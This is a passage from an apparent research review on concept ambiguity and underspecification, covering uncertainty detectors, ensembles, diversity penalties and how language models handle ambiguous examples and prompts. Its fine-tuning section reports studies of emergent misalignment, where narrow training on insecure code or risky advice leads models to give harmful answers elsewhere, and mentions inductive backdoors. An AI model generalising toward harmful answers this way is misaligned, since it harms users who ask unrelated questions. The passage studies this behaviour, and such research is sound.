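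SNGP has done well in practice despite its weak guarantees. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built numerical prediction tasks for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. SNGP was one of the two methods, out of 17, that came closest to the correct values. But in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) found that methods of this family detect unfamiliar data well but are poorly calibrated when the data shift gradually. Postels and colleagues also link feature collapse to shortcuts, since a network that can rely on a spurious correlation has less need to preserve the other information in an image.

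### How far away is a conflict input?

If the network has discarded information about the smile, it represents a smiling face marked SAD like any other image marked SAD, so no measure of distance between representations can flag it. If the network has kept that information, the detector still has to find this one changed feature among differences in lighting, pose, hair and background.

Suppose there are 1,000 such irrelevant dimensions, each with a variance of 1. Two ordinary images with the same label are typically √2,000 ≈ 44.72 units apart. Flipping the smile adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance, which increases the distance to √2,004 ≈ 44.77. The distances between ordinary pairs vary by about 1 unit either way, so a difference of 0.05 is too small to detect. A detector that measured each image's distance from the average SAD image would do slightly better, but its AUC would be only about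 0.525.

Mahalanobis distance could detect the same smile easily. It divides the distance along each direction by how much the training data vary in that direction, so a small change in a normally steady feature has a large effect. If the strength of the smile varies by only 0.2 within each class, the flip is ten times as large as the normal variation, and the AUC rises to about 0.93. A detector that used only the smile would be almost perfect. The information about the smile is the same in all these cases, but only someone who already suspected the smile would know to isolate it.

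The closest published test uses inputs that share a misleading feature with the training data but belong to none of its classes. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of a boat on water, shown to a classifier that has learned to associate water with one of its labels. Methods based on internal features were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that lacked the misleading background, but inputs that had it remained difficult to detect. A smiling face with the word SAD may be harder still, because both the word and the expression are familiar, whereas the boat is new.

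An alarm would also give a developer too little information. SNGP and similar methods can flag an image as unusual, but a face with a hat or a blurred photograph could set off the same alarm. The recommended prediction for an unfamiliar input gives every label equal probability. With two labels, that is 50% each, which happens to be a sensible answer to the conflict. With ten emotions, it would be 10% each, whereas a prediction that reflected the two concepts would give half the probability to "happy", half to "sad" and none to the other eight.

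*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, giving each input one score for how easily the predicted class could be confused with another and one for how poorly the predicted class fits the input. Separate scores help, but the confusion score would not necessarily detect concept ambiguity. In the two-feature example, if each class were a round cloud of points with a variance of 1, the conflict image would be e¹⁶, or about nine million, times more probable under "sad" than under "happy". The confusion score would be close to zero, so only the other score could flag the image. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that SNGP does not capture uncertainty between separate groups of weight settings that each explain the data.

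### When a classifier has no reason to learn the difference

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these weaknesses are built into the approach. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't require it to learn features that would separate those classes from everything else.

In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It classified the three familiar classes with 95% accuracy, but its representations of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. A network can tell cats from trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have. A network that processes captions could likewise fail to separate a smile from familiar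 inputs.

To measure how much of the problem comes from information missing from the network's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using those features. Unlike a real detector, the oracle is trained on examples of both kinds. Even so, it made errors on difficult collections of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, but they tested only linear oracles, and a more flexible one might avoid some of them.

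Where the features did contain the difference, irrelevant dimensions often hid it, as in the example of the smile and the 1,000 irrelevant dimensions. The researchers used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in the network's features, then measured Mahalanobis distance along those directions alone. This raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them once and reuse them for every collection.

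Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and images. A classifier trained with labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs detected them with AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00, while no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. In one test on text, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.88. These figures are based on one kind of signal, the change in a network's representation when parts of it are switched off, so they don't set a limit for every detector.

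According to Li and colleagues, confidence-based detection also confuses uncertainty about an image's label with unfamiliarity of the image itself. A photograph of several objects may have several correct labels, so a good classifier should be unsure which one to give, even though the photograph is ordinary. When the researchers compared such photographs from ImageNet with unfamiliar ones, confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

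One of their language tests is less convincing. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI pairs are labeled for the same task with the same three answers, so high confidence on them may often be justified.

Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. Combining distance with confidence did not consistently help. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding an extra class for "anything else" worked when the unfamiliar images resembled that class's training examples. A network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or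 mice. An extra class would therefore probably flag conflict images only if the developer could train it on examples of them.

### Better representations and better distances

The main reply to Li and colleagues is that larger pretrained networks keep more information, so the choice of detector matters less. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared two very different detectors in 59 combinations of network and task. One measured Mahalanobis distance from a single average, and the other measured how typical a representation was of its surroundings. Each detector did better on some tasks in weaker networks, but in the strongest networks both did well and the gap between them almost disappeared. With features from DINOv3, a large image network pretrained without labels,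 the second detector separated CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC of 0.943. These sets are hard to separate because both contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals.

Li and colleagues had also tested the effect of scale. With their largest network, a version of the earlier DINOv2, the oracle's AUC was still more than 0.05 below 1 on a difficult set of ImageNet-like photographs, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. The two groups used different networks and test images, so their results are compatible. Scale clearly helps with new kinds of objects, but neither group tested new combinations of familiar features.

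Pretraining helps less if the developer then trains the whole network on a narrow task. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 detected out-of-distribution inputs well without further training, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network compresses its input as far as possible while keeping what it needs to predict the labels, it discards every feature that is independent of the classes. For example, a network trained only on X-rays doesn't need to represent that its inputs are X-rays. This may be why networks trained on medical images can mistake handwritten digits for familiar inputs.

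The theorem doesn't determine whether a network discards the smile in a confounded training set, because the smile always matches the label there and so is not independent of it. The word also predicts the smile perfectly, so representing both takes no more bits than representing one. Compression in this sense gives the network no reason to discard the smile, though gradient descent may still fail to learn it.

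Their experiments suggest that a detector using pretrained features catches images from other domains far more reliably than new classes from the same domain. The researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and measured how many unfamiliar ones also passed. With DINOv2 features and no further training, 0.9% of images from other domains passed, compared with 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain. For a ResNet fine-tuned on the narrow task, the figures were 38.9% and 61.8%. A smiling face marked SAD comes from the same domain as the training images and doesn't belong to a new class, so the 0.9% figure is a poor guide to how often a detector would miss it.

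The best distance also depends on the network. *CORE* (2026) reports that, in one combined method, Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance on features from convolutional networks. On a vision Transformer, distance to the nearest training examples had an AUC of 0.36, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than ordinary ones.

A developer could instead measure distance in an earlier layer, where the network has discarded less information. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. In the last hidden layer, the mouse's features are close to a cat's, but in an earlier layer they are still far apart. A distance-aware output attached to the earlier layer matched or beat methods that require retraining with spectral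 normalisation.

Jimenez and Katzfuss choose a layer that separates the classes well but still shows enough variation within each class, which they define as more than 20% of the total variation. In HappyFaces, a layer could meet this requirement by preserving differences in lighting, pose and hair. The test could not show whether the layer also preserves the smile separately from the word, because no SAD image in the training set contains a smile.

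## Whether independently trained networks disagree

Developers can also look for a warning by training several networks and comparing their answers. A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often three to ten, with the same architecture and training data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples, both set by a random seed. The developer averages their predictions and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

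Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, describe the usual measure:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Entropy is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. The table applies the formula to ten classifiers from the two-feature example when they are shown a smiling face marked with the word SAD. Some classifiers use only the word (weights 2 and 0), and the others use only the smile (weights 0 and 6).

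| Members using the word | Members using the smile | Average probability of "sad" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99.8% | 0 bits |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.45 bits |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.98 bits |

On ordinary images, all three ensembles are 99.8% confident and their members do not disagree, so validation would still reveal nothing. Disagreement can provide a warning only once the first conflict input arrives, and only if the members have chosen different concepts.

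### When the random seed changes the rule

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect such differences. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In the paper's simplest example, an epidemic, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference, just as the HappyFaces images determine only 3a + b. Two pairs of β and D that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the starting guess for D determines which pair gradient descent finds.

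The main test on photographs used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In 113 categories, pairs of networks gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary photographs and to 51% of photographs from ObjectNet, which shows the same categories in unusual settings.

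These figures show that the seed matters, but not that the networks had learned different concepts. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and networks that make so many mistakes will often make different ones. A test on language models is closer to concept ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, so they were about equally good at the task. But depending on the seed, they varied much more in how far they relied on a shortcut, associating professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

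In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, all from the same pretrained weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, MNLI. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which separates two rules by using sentence pairs with overlapping wording. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

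An ensemble of these copies would often have disagreed about such pairs. But the copies were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, including two with pairs where a simple shortcut gives the wrong answer. MNLI is not fully confounded either, since it includes some pairs of sentences that share most of their words but don't follow from each other.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets, using a fully confounded training set. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, or had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The string ")(" is a conflict input because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is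 not properly nested.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training data. On conflict strings, the 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay all followed the counting rule. Of the 90 three-layer networks, 20 almost always followed the counting rule, 13 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and the rest fell in between. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data made a difference of more than 90 percentage points in the share of conflict strings labelled according to the nesting rule.

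### When every network makes the same choice

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on their synthetic data with equally simple 5-slabs, where different networks rely on different slabs. Each network scored only about 75% because the training set was small, but ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%.

They then trained networks on data with many perfectly predictive 7-slabs and one linear feature that carried no information in half the examples. A classifier that uses only the linear feature can reach 75% accuracy. Every network relied on that feature, learned nearly the same boundary and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. The experiment measured accuracy rather than disagreement, but networks that make the same mistakes would rarely disagree.

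*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) repeated the earlier tests of confounded cues with ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks. All 100 followed colour rather than scale, shape or orientation on the simple shapes, and all followed ethnicity on the face photographs. A later version, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, added celebrity photographs, on which all 100 followed pale skin rather than an oval face.

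These counts record only the cue that each network followed most, so the networks could still have disagreed on some images, especially faces. But the counts suggest that few networks, if any, would prefer another cue. If each network had a 3% chance of preferring another cue, 100 networks in a row would make the same choice only about 5% of the time.

### Close rivals and easy winners

The two-feature example shows why the gap in simplicity matters. Every training step changes the two weights in the same three-to-one ratio, so training never changes the part of the random starting weights that raises one feature's weight while lowering the other's. This part differs between networks, but it matters less the longer training lasts and the stronger the word is.

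Suppose each weight's starting value is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training stops when the logit reaches 6. The table shows how often a linear classifier follows the weaker feature on a conflict image, and how often five such classifiers all give the same label.

| Strengths of word and smile | One classifier follows the smile | All five agree |
|---|---|---|
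| 3 and 1 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 2 and 1 | 2% | 89% |
| 1.5 and 1 | 8% | 65% |
| 1.1 and 1 | 35% | 12% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 6% |

Networks in an ordinary ensemble therefore tend to disagree, revealing the ambiguity, when the concepts are about equally easy to learn, and to agree when one is much easier. More training can also hide the ambiguity by making the networks agree. With strengths of 1.5 and 1, raising the training logit from 6 to 9.21 increases the chance that all five networks agree from 65% to 92%.

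The experiments fit this pattern. The networks disagreed when the competing features were equally simple slabs, but agreed when one was a linear feature or a colour. In HappyFaces, large printed capitals are probably so much easier to learn than a smile that the networks in an ensemble would all rely on the capitals and show no disagreement.

The size of the gap depends on the network as well as on the concepts. In the bracket experiment, one-layer networks never learned nesting, while two-layer networks tended to learn it. Weight decay made networks of the same depth behave more alike, favouring counting in one-layer and three-layer networks but nesting in two-layer ones. A routine training setting can therefore remove the disagreement that would have been a warning. McCoy and colleagues describe a similar result from 2018, in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of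 network on data that fitted two rules. Some kinds always learned the same rule, while others varied from run to run.

Pretraining can also make members more alike. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same basin. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) found that image networks from the same basin make the same mistakes more consistently than networks trained from different starting weights. But networks with the same starting point do not always end up in the same basin. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 copies of BERT fell into separate basins, one for those that used syntax and another for those that relied on overlapping words.

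### Disagreement about something else

Members of an ensemble may disagree even when they have all chosen the same concept. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups, with a different colour for each group. They then showed them uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training set. When colour had matched the group in 95% or 100% of training images, the networks gave confident, conflicting answers to most of the zeros. Three networks that had all learned the same colour rule could behave this way, because the rule gives no answer for an uncoloured digit. On a conflict input, where the colour is present, they could all agree. Wimmer and colleagues note that every member of an ensemble can follow the same shortcut.

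In studies from 2026, disagreement also depended on what the experimenters changed. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three networks that outlined brain tumours disagreed more when the experimenters corrupted the scans, while a single network's confidence did not change. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied three networks that used the same fixed features to predict what would happen next in a simulated environment. Their disagreement rose by only 13% when the experimenters changed the scene's appearance, and by 24% to 28% when they substituted a different history. The networks had little training, which may have affected the results. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensembles never compare an input with the training data. Developers therefore have to test whether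 an ensemble's members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Training networks to disagree

If members don't choose different concepts by chance, a developer can force them to. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network in the ordinary way and then a second with an extra penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "sad", the penalty is

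−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

Suppose the first network uses only the word and is 99.8% confident that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad". The penalty is 5.3 if the second network also uses only the word, 0.69 if it has the balanced weights 1 and 3, and 0.005 if it uses only the smile. All three versions fit the labelled images equally well, so training favours the one with the lowest penalty, which uses only the smile. The two networks' average confidence that the image is "sad" is then 50%.

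Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two perfectly confounded features. If the first network uses one feature and the unlabelled data contain all the combinations missing from the training data, the best second network uses the other feature. They also tested three fully confounded image sets, measuring accuracy on the harder feature. For the results with the penalty, they report the better of two networks.

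| Easy feature and harder feature | Ordinary training | Penalty, unlabelled images like the test images | Penalty, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit shape | 12% or 27% | 90% | 90% |
| Digit and clothing | 53% | 95% | 89% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50% | 73% | 58% |

Ordinary training has two figures in the first row because the two colour tests used different sets of digits. In the last column, which is the more realistic test, the unlabelled images for digits and vehicles showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, and most of the gain disappeared.

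The penalty also lowered confidence on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of objects, although these were not conflict inputs. Ordinary ensembles often classified them with more than 90% confidence, while most predictions from the penalised ensembles were below 70%. Accuracy on photographs of familiar kinds of objects fell only from 92% to 91.2%.

The main limitation the paper states is that its method depends on the choice of unlabelled images. If these are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can use the word on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones, without learning anything about the smile. Pagliardini and colleagues add that a complex feature isn't necessarily better than a simple one, so someone still has to choose between the alternatives their method finds.

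Scimeca and colleagues had less success with similar penalties. The table shows two of the five they tried, using real unlabelled images that mixed the cues. The accuracy figures are for held-out images where all the cues agreed.

| Penalty | Members following colour | Accuracy on shapes | Members following ethnicity | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Based on mutual information, as in DivDis | 91% | 74% | 92% | 90% |
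| Based on KL divergence | 68% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

The KL penalty moved the most members in these two rows, but random guessing would score 33% on the shapes and 50% on the faces. Many of its members evidently no longer fitted the training distribution, so their disagreement is poor evidence that both concepts fit it.

Because a developer may have no unlabelled conflict images, Scimeca and colleagues trained an image generator on the confounded images alone. It sometimes produced new combinations of cues. Penalising agreement on these synthetic images moved 4% to 11% of members away from colour, 2% to 23% away from ethnicity and at most 9% away from pale skin. The generator's training had to be stopped at the right time, because with more training it mostly reproduced the original combinations.

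*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more hypotheses did not remove this dependence on the choice of algorithm.

Other methods look for alternatives without training on conflict images. Different starting weights do not always produce different models, so Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, push networks to respond to different changes in each training image. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, add small adjustable layers to a trained network and search for layer settings that keep the network's accuracy but change its predictions. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) randomly changes one layer of a trained network, then adjusts the next layer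 to restore the network's behaviour on familiar data.

In the two-feature example, such a search could expose the ambiguity by lowering the word's weight from 1.8 to 1 and raising the smile's from 0.6 to 3. These balanced weights leave every training logit unchanged, but confidence on the conflict image falls from 99.2% to 50%. In a real network, this works only if the layers still carry information about the smile. The search could also find many alternatives that nobody would have meant, like the twenty boundaries that Lee and colleagues found in their toy problem. When a method rewards disagreement, disagreement alone doesn't show that a task has two plausible concepts, so a person has to examine what the networks disagree about.

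## Ambiguous examples given to language models

Most of the networks described so far learned their task from a single labelled dataset. A large language model is first pretrained on vast amounts of text, so it may already represent both concepts before anyone shows it an example. It also produces words, so it could in principle report that its examples fit two rules. Developers can put examples in the model's prompt or use them for fine-tuning, which changes its weights, and the evidence differs between the two methods.

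### Examples in a prompt

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so gradient starvation can't explain why the model would ignore one of two rules. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) tested whether two versions of GPT-3 would do so anyway. Each prompt contained sixteen labelled texts that fitted two rules. In one case, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 texts where the rules conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews.

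Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to most of the alternatives, which included the review's length and final punctuation mark. A program that detects an exclamation mark is much shorter than one that detects a favourable opinion, so description length in an ordinary programming language would wrongly predict a preference for punctuation. Pretraining has probably made sentiment easy for these models to use.

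The two versions differed on pairs of sentences whose labels could indicate either whether the second sentence followed from the first or whether the text came from government documents or fiction. When these two readings conflicted, the base version labeled 88% of pairs by source, compared with 29% for the version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Neither version clearly favored one reading in toxic comment detection.

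Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative rule, such as length or topic. The table shows how often the models followed that rule on conflict inputs, averaged over all tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 31% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 63% | 55% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 45% | 55% |
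| An explanation after each example | 61% | 64% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones that fit only the alternative rule | 66% | 52% |

In the last row, eight of the sixteen examples contradict the usual rule, yet the instruction-trained version still followed that rule on almost half the conflict inputs. Explanations shifted it away from the usual rule more than clear examples did. Si and colleagues recorded the models' labels but not their probabilities, so the results show which rule the models followed but not how confident they were.

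Clear examples had a much larger effect in a small test in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where the model had to pick a number from a list. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number". Changing the second example to [3, 4] → 4 rules out "first". The model picked the even number 94% of the time with the clear examples and never with the ambiguous ones. Yang, Li and colleagues count the ambiguous result as a failure, but those examples gave the model no reason to prefer "even" to "first".

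A few clear examples can be enough for a model to follow the intended rule. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, on turning verbs into the past tense. Some examples also fitted the rule "copy the input", as "cut" would, because its past tense is the same. Even when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, accuracy was 95%. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous and clear examples on models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Clear examples gave higher accuracy, and their advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

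The rule a model follows can also change during pretraining without any visible sign. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models simple sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could answer the next sum with the correct result or with the next number in the sequence. They tested OLMo3-32B, an open model whose developers released many checkpoints (copies saved during training).

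| Text processed in pretraining | Sums answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion tokens | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion tokens | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion tokens | 81.7% |

During pretraining, the model's preferred answer changed abruptly, and so did the probabilities of the two answers. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed the switch. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not eliminate it. Larger models followed the intended rule more often, but they switched in the same way on harder tasks.

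Newer models can also give examples too much weight. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts whose examples consistently followed a false scientific rule, then asked a question about the real world. The wording hinted that the rule was, for instance, someone's personal theory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 50% of the time and the false rule's answer 40% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave them 13% and 82% of the time. Only the false rule fits these examples, so they are not strictly ambiguous, but the model still has to work out whether the rule applies to the question. Scale alone did not help. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models tested, accuracy on ordinary tasks with examples rose from 45% to 72%, while the preference for true answers over the false rule's answers fell slightly, from 28% to 24%.

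### Fine-tuning on narrow data

Fine-tuning sets can be fully confounded in the same way as HappyFaces. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of about 4,000 restaurant reviews from which the researchers removed all positive reviews that didn't mention "ambiance" and all negative reviews that did. The model learned to predict a positive review when that word appeared. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) builds a similar confound into pairs of good and bad answers, for example by putting an irrelevant date in the good ones.

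Betley and colleagues found a more worrying case in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how further training on insecure code can make a safety-trained model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In one example, the code copies a file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it. A test question might be what to do about an annoying husband.

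The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "cause harm whatever the request". Both rules lead to the same behavior on programming requests, including held-out ones, but to different responses to the prompt about the husband.

Later researchers, including Turner and colleagues, produced the effect with other narrow data, such as risky financial advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured it in three models, each fine-tuned on harmful material about one subject. Each model answered 168 questions outside that subject, eight times per question.

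| Subject of the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sports | 27.3% |

The models clearly applied what they learned beyond the training subject, but most of their answers were not misaligned, so saying that they learned the broad rule is a simplification. By contrast, a HappyFaces network that follows the word does so on nearly every conflict image.

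According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is much easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability. The narrow rule would leave the model's good behaviour in other subjects unchanged, but it needs an extra condition, "only in this subject", which no training example rewards. The broad rule fits the training examples equally well without that condition, just as the word fits HappyFaces without the smile.

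Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The largest such difference shrank as they added test questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. This is weak evidence that no narrow solution exists because, as they acknowledge, training may have reached the same region of parameter space under every schedule.

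Fine-tuning can also erase earlier safety training, which may account for some of the harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though they presumably contain no harmful lesson to generalise. Concept ambiguity is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

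The outcome also depends on the model's stage of pretraining. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. McCoy and colleagues found similar variation between random seeds in BERT.

A later study by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), found other cases where narrow behaviour in the training data led to broader behaviour. Wen and colleagues adapted one of its ideas by prompting OLMo3-32B with 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as his dog's name, that together identified Hitler. After two trillion tokens of pretraining, the model named Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions, such as his doctor's name, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. A model can therefore identify the person its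 examples describe without reliably using that identity to answer other questions.

### Underspecified instructions

Written instructions leave choices open too. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for programs that advise travellers, write product descriptions or explain code, and left some out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were good at guessing formats, such as starting with a summary, and worse at guessing requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

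These guesses were less stable than the models' responses to stated requirements. When a newer version replaced a model, a drop of more than 20% was almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Developers can't solve this by stating every requirement, because accuracy fell by up to 19% as prompts became longer. A working prompt may therefore depend on a choice that the model made silently and that its next version could make differently.

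### Clarifying questions and stated confidence

A language model could reveal an ambiguity by asking what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models first answered the questions, then judged in a separate test whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows five of the models' results without reference passages.

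| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarifying question asked when ambiguous | Clarifying question asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

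Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise an ambiguity without showing it. The first and third columns support this, but the second column weakens it. Qwen2.5-14B labelled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgments are nearly useless for telling them apart. GPT-4.1 did better, but if half of all questions were ambiguous, only 59% of those it flagged would be ambiguous. The prompt in the first test also included an instruction to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. Newer models may ask them more often.

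*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people carrying out instructions rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while language models sometimes did, for example by offering two possible meanings of "the previous one".

A model that doesn't ask for clarification might still be less confident in its answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one correct answer. The second had several and asked for any one of them, such as either main faction in the English Civil War. The third used vague expressions in place of key details, so that no reading was more likely than another and the right response was to ask for clarification.

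Researchers applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models and tested how well each measure ranked good responses above bad ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one.

| Measure | Questions with one answer | The same questions mixed with ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.438 |
| Spread of meanings among repeated answers (semantic entropy) | 0.589 | 0.444 |
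| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.422 |

All 16 uncertainty measures got worse when the researchers added ambiguous questions. Ambiguity tended to lower the estimates, while having several correct answers raised them. A user relying on such a measure could get a warning about a harmless request to name any desert animal but not about a question with a missing detail. One likely reason ambiguity lowered the estimates is that the model uses the same interpretation each time, so its repeated answers agree.

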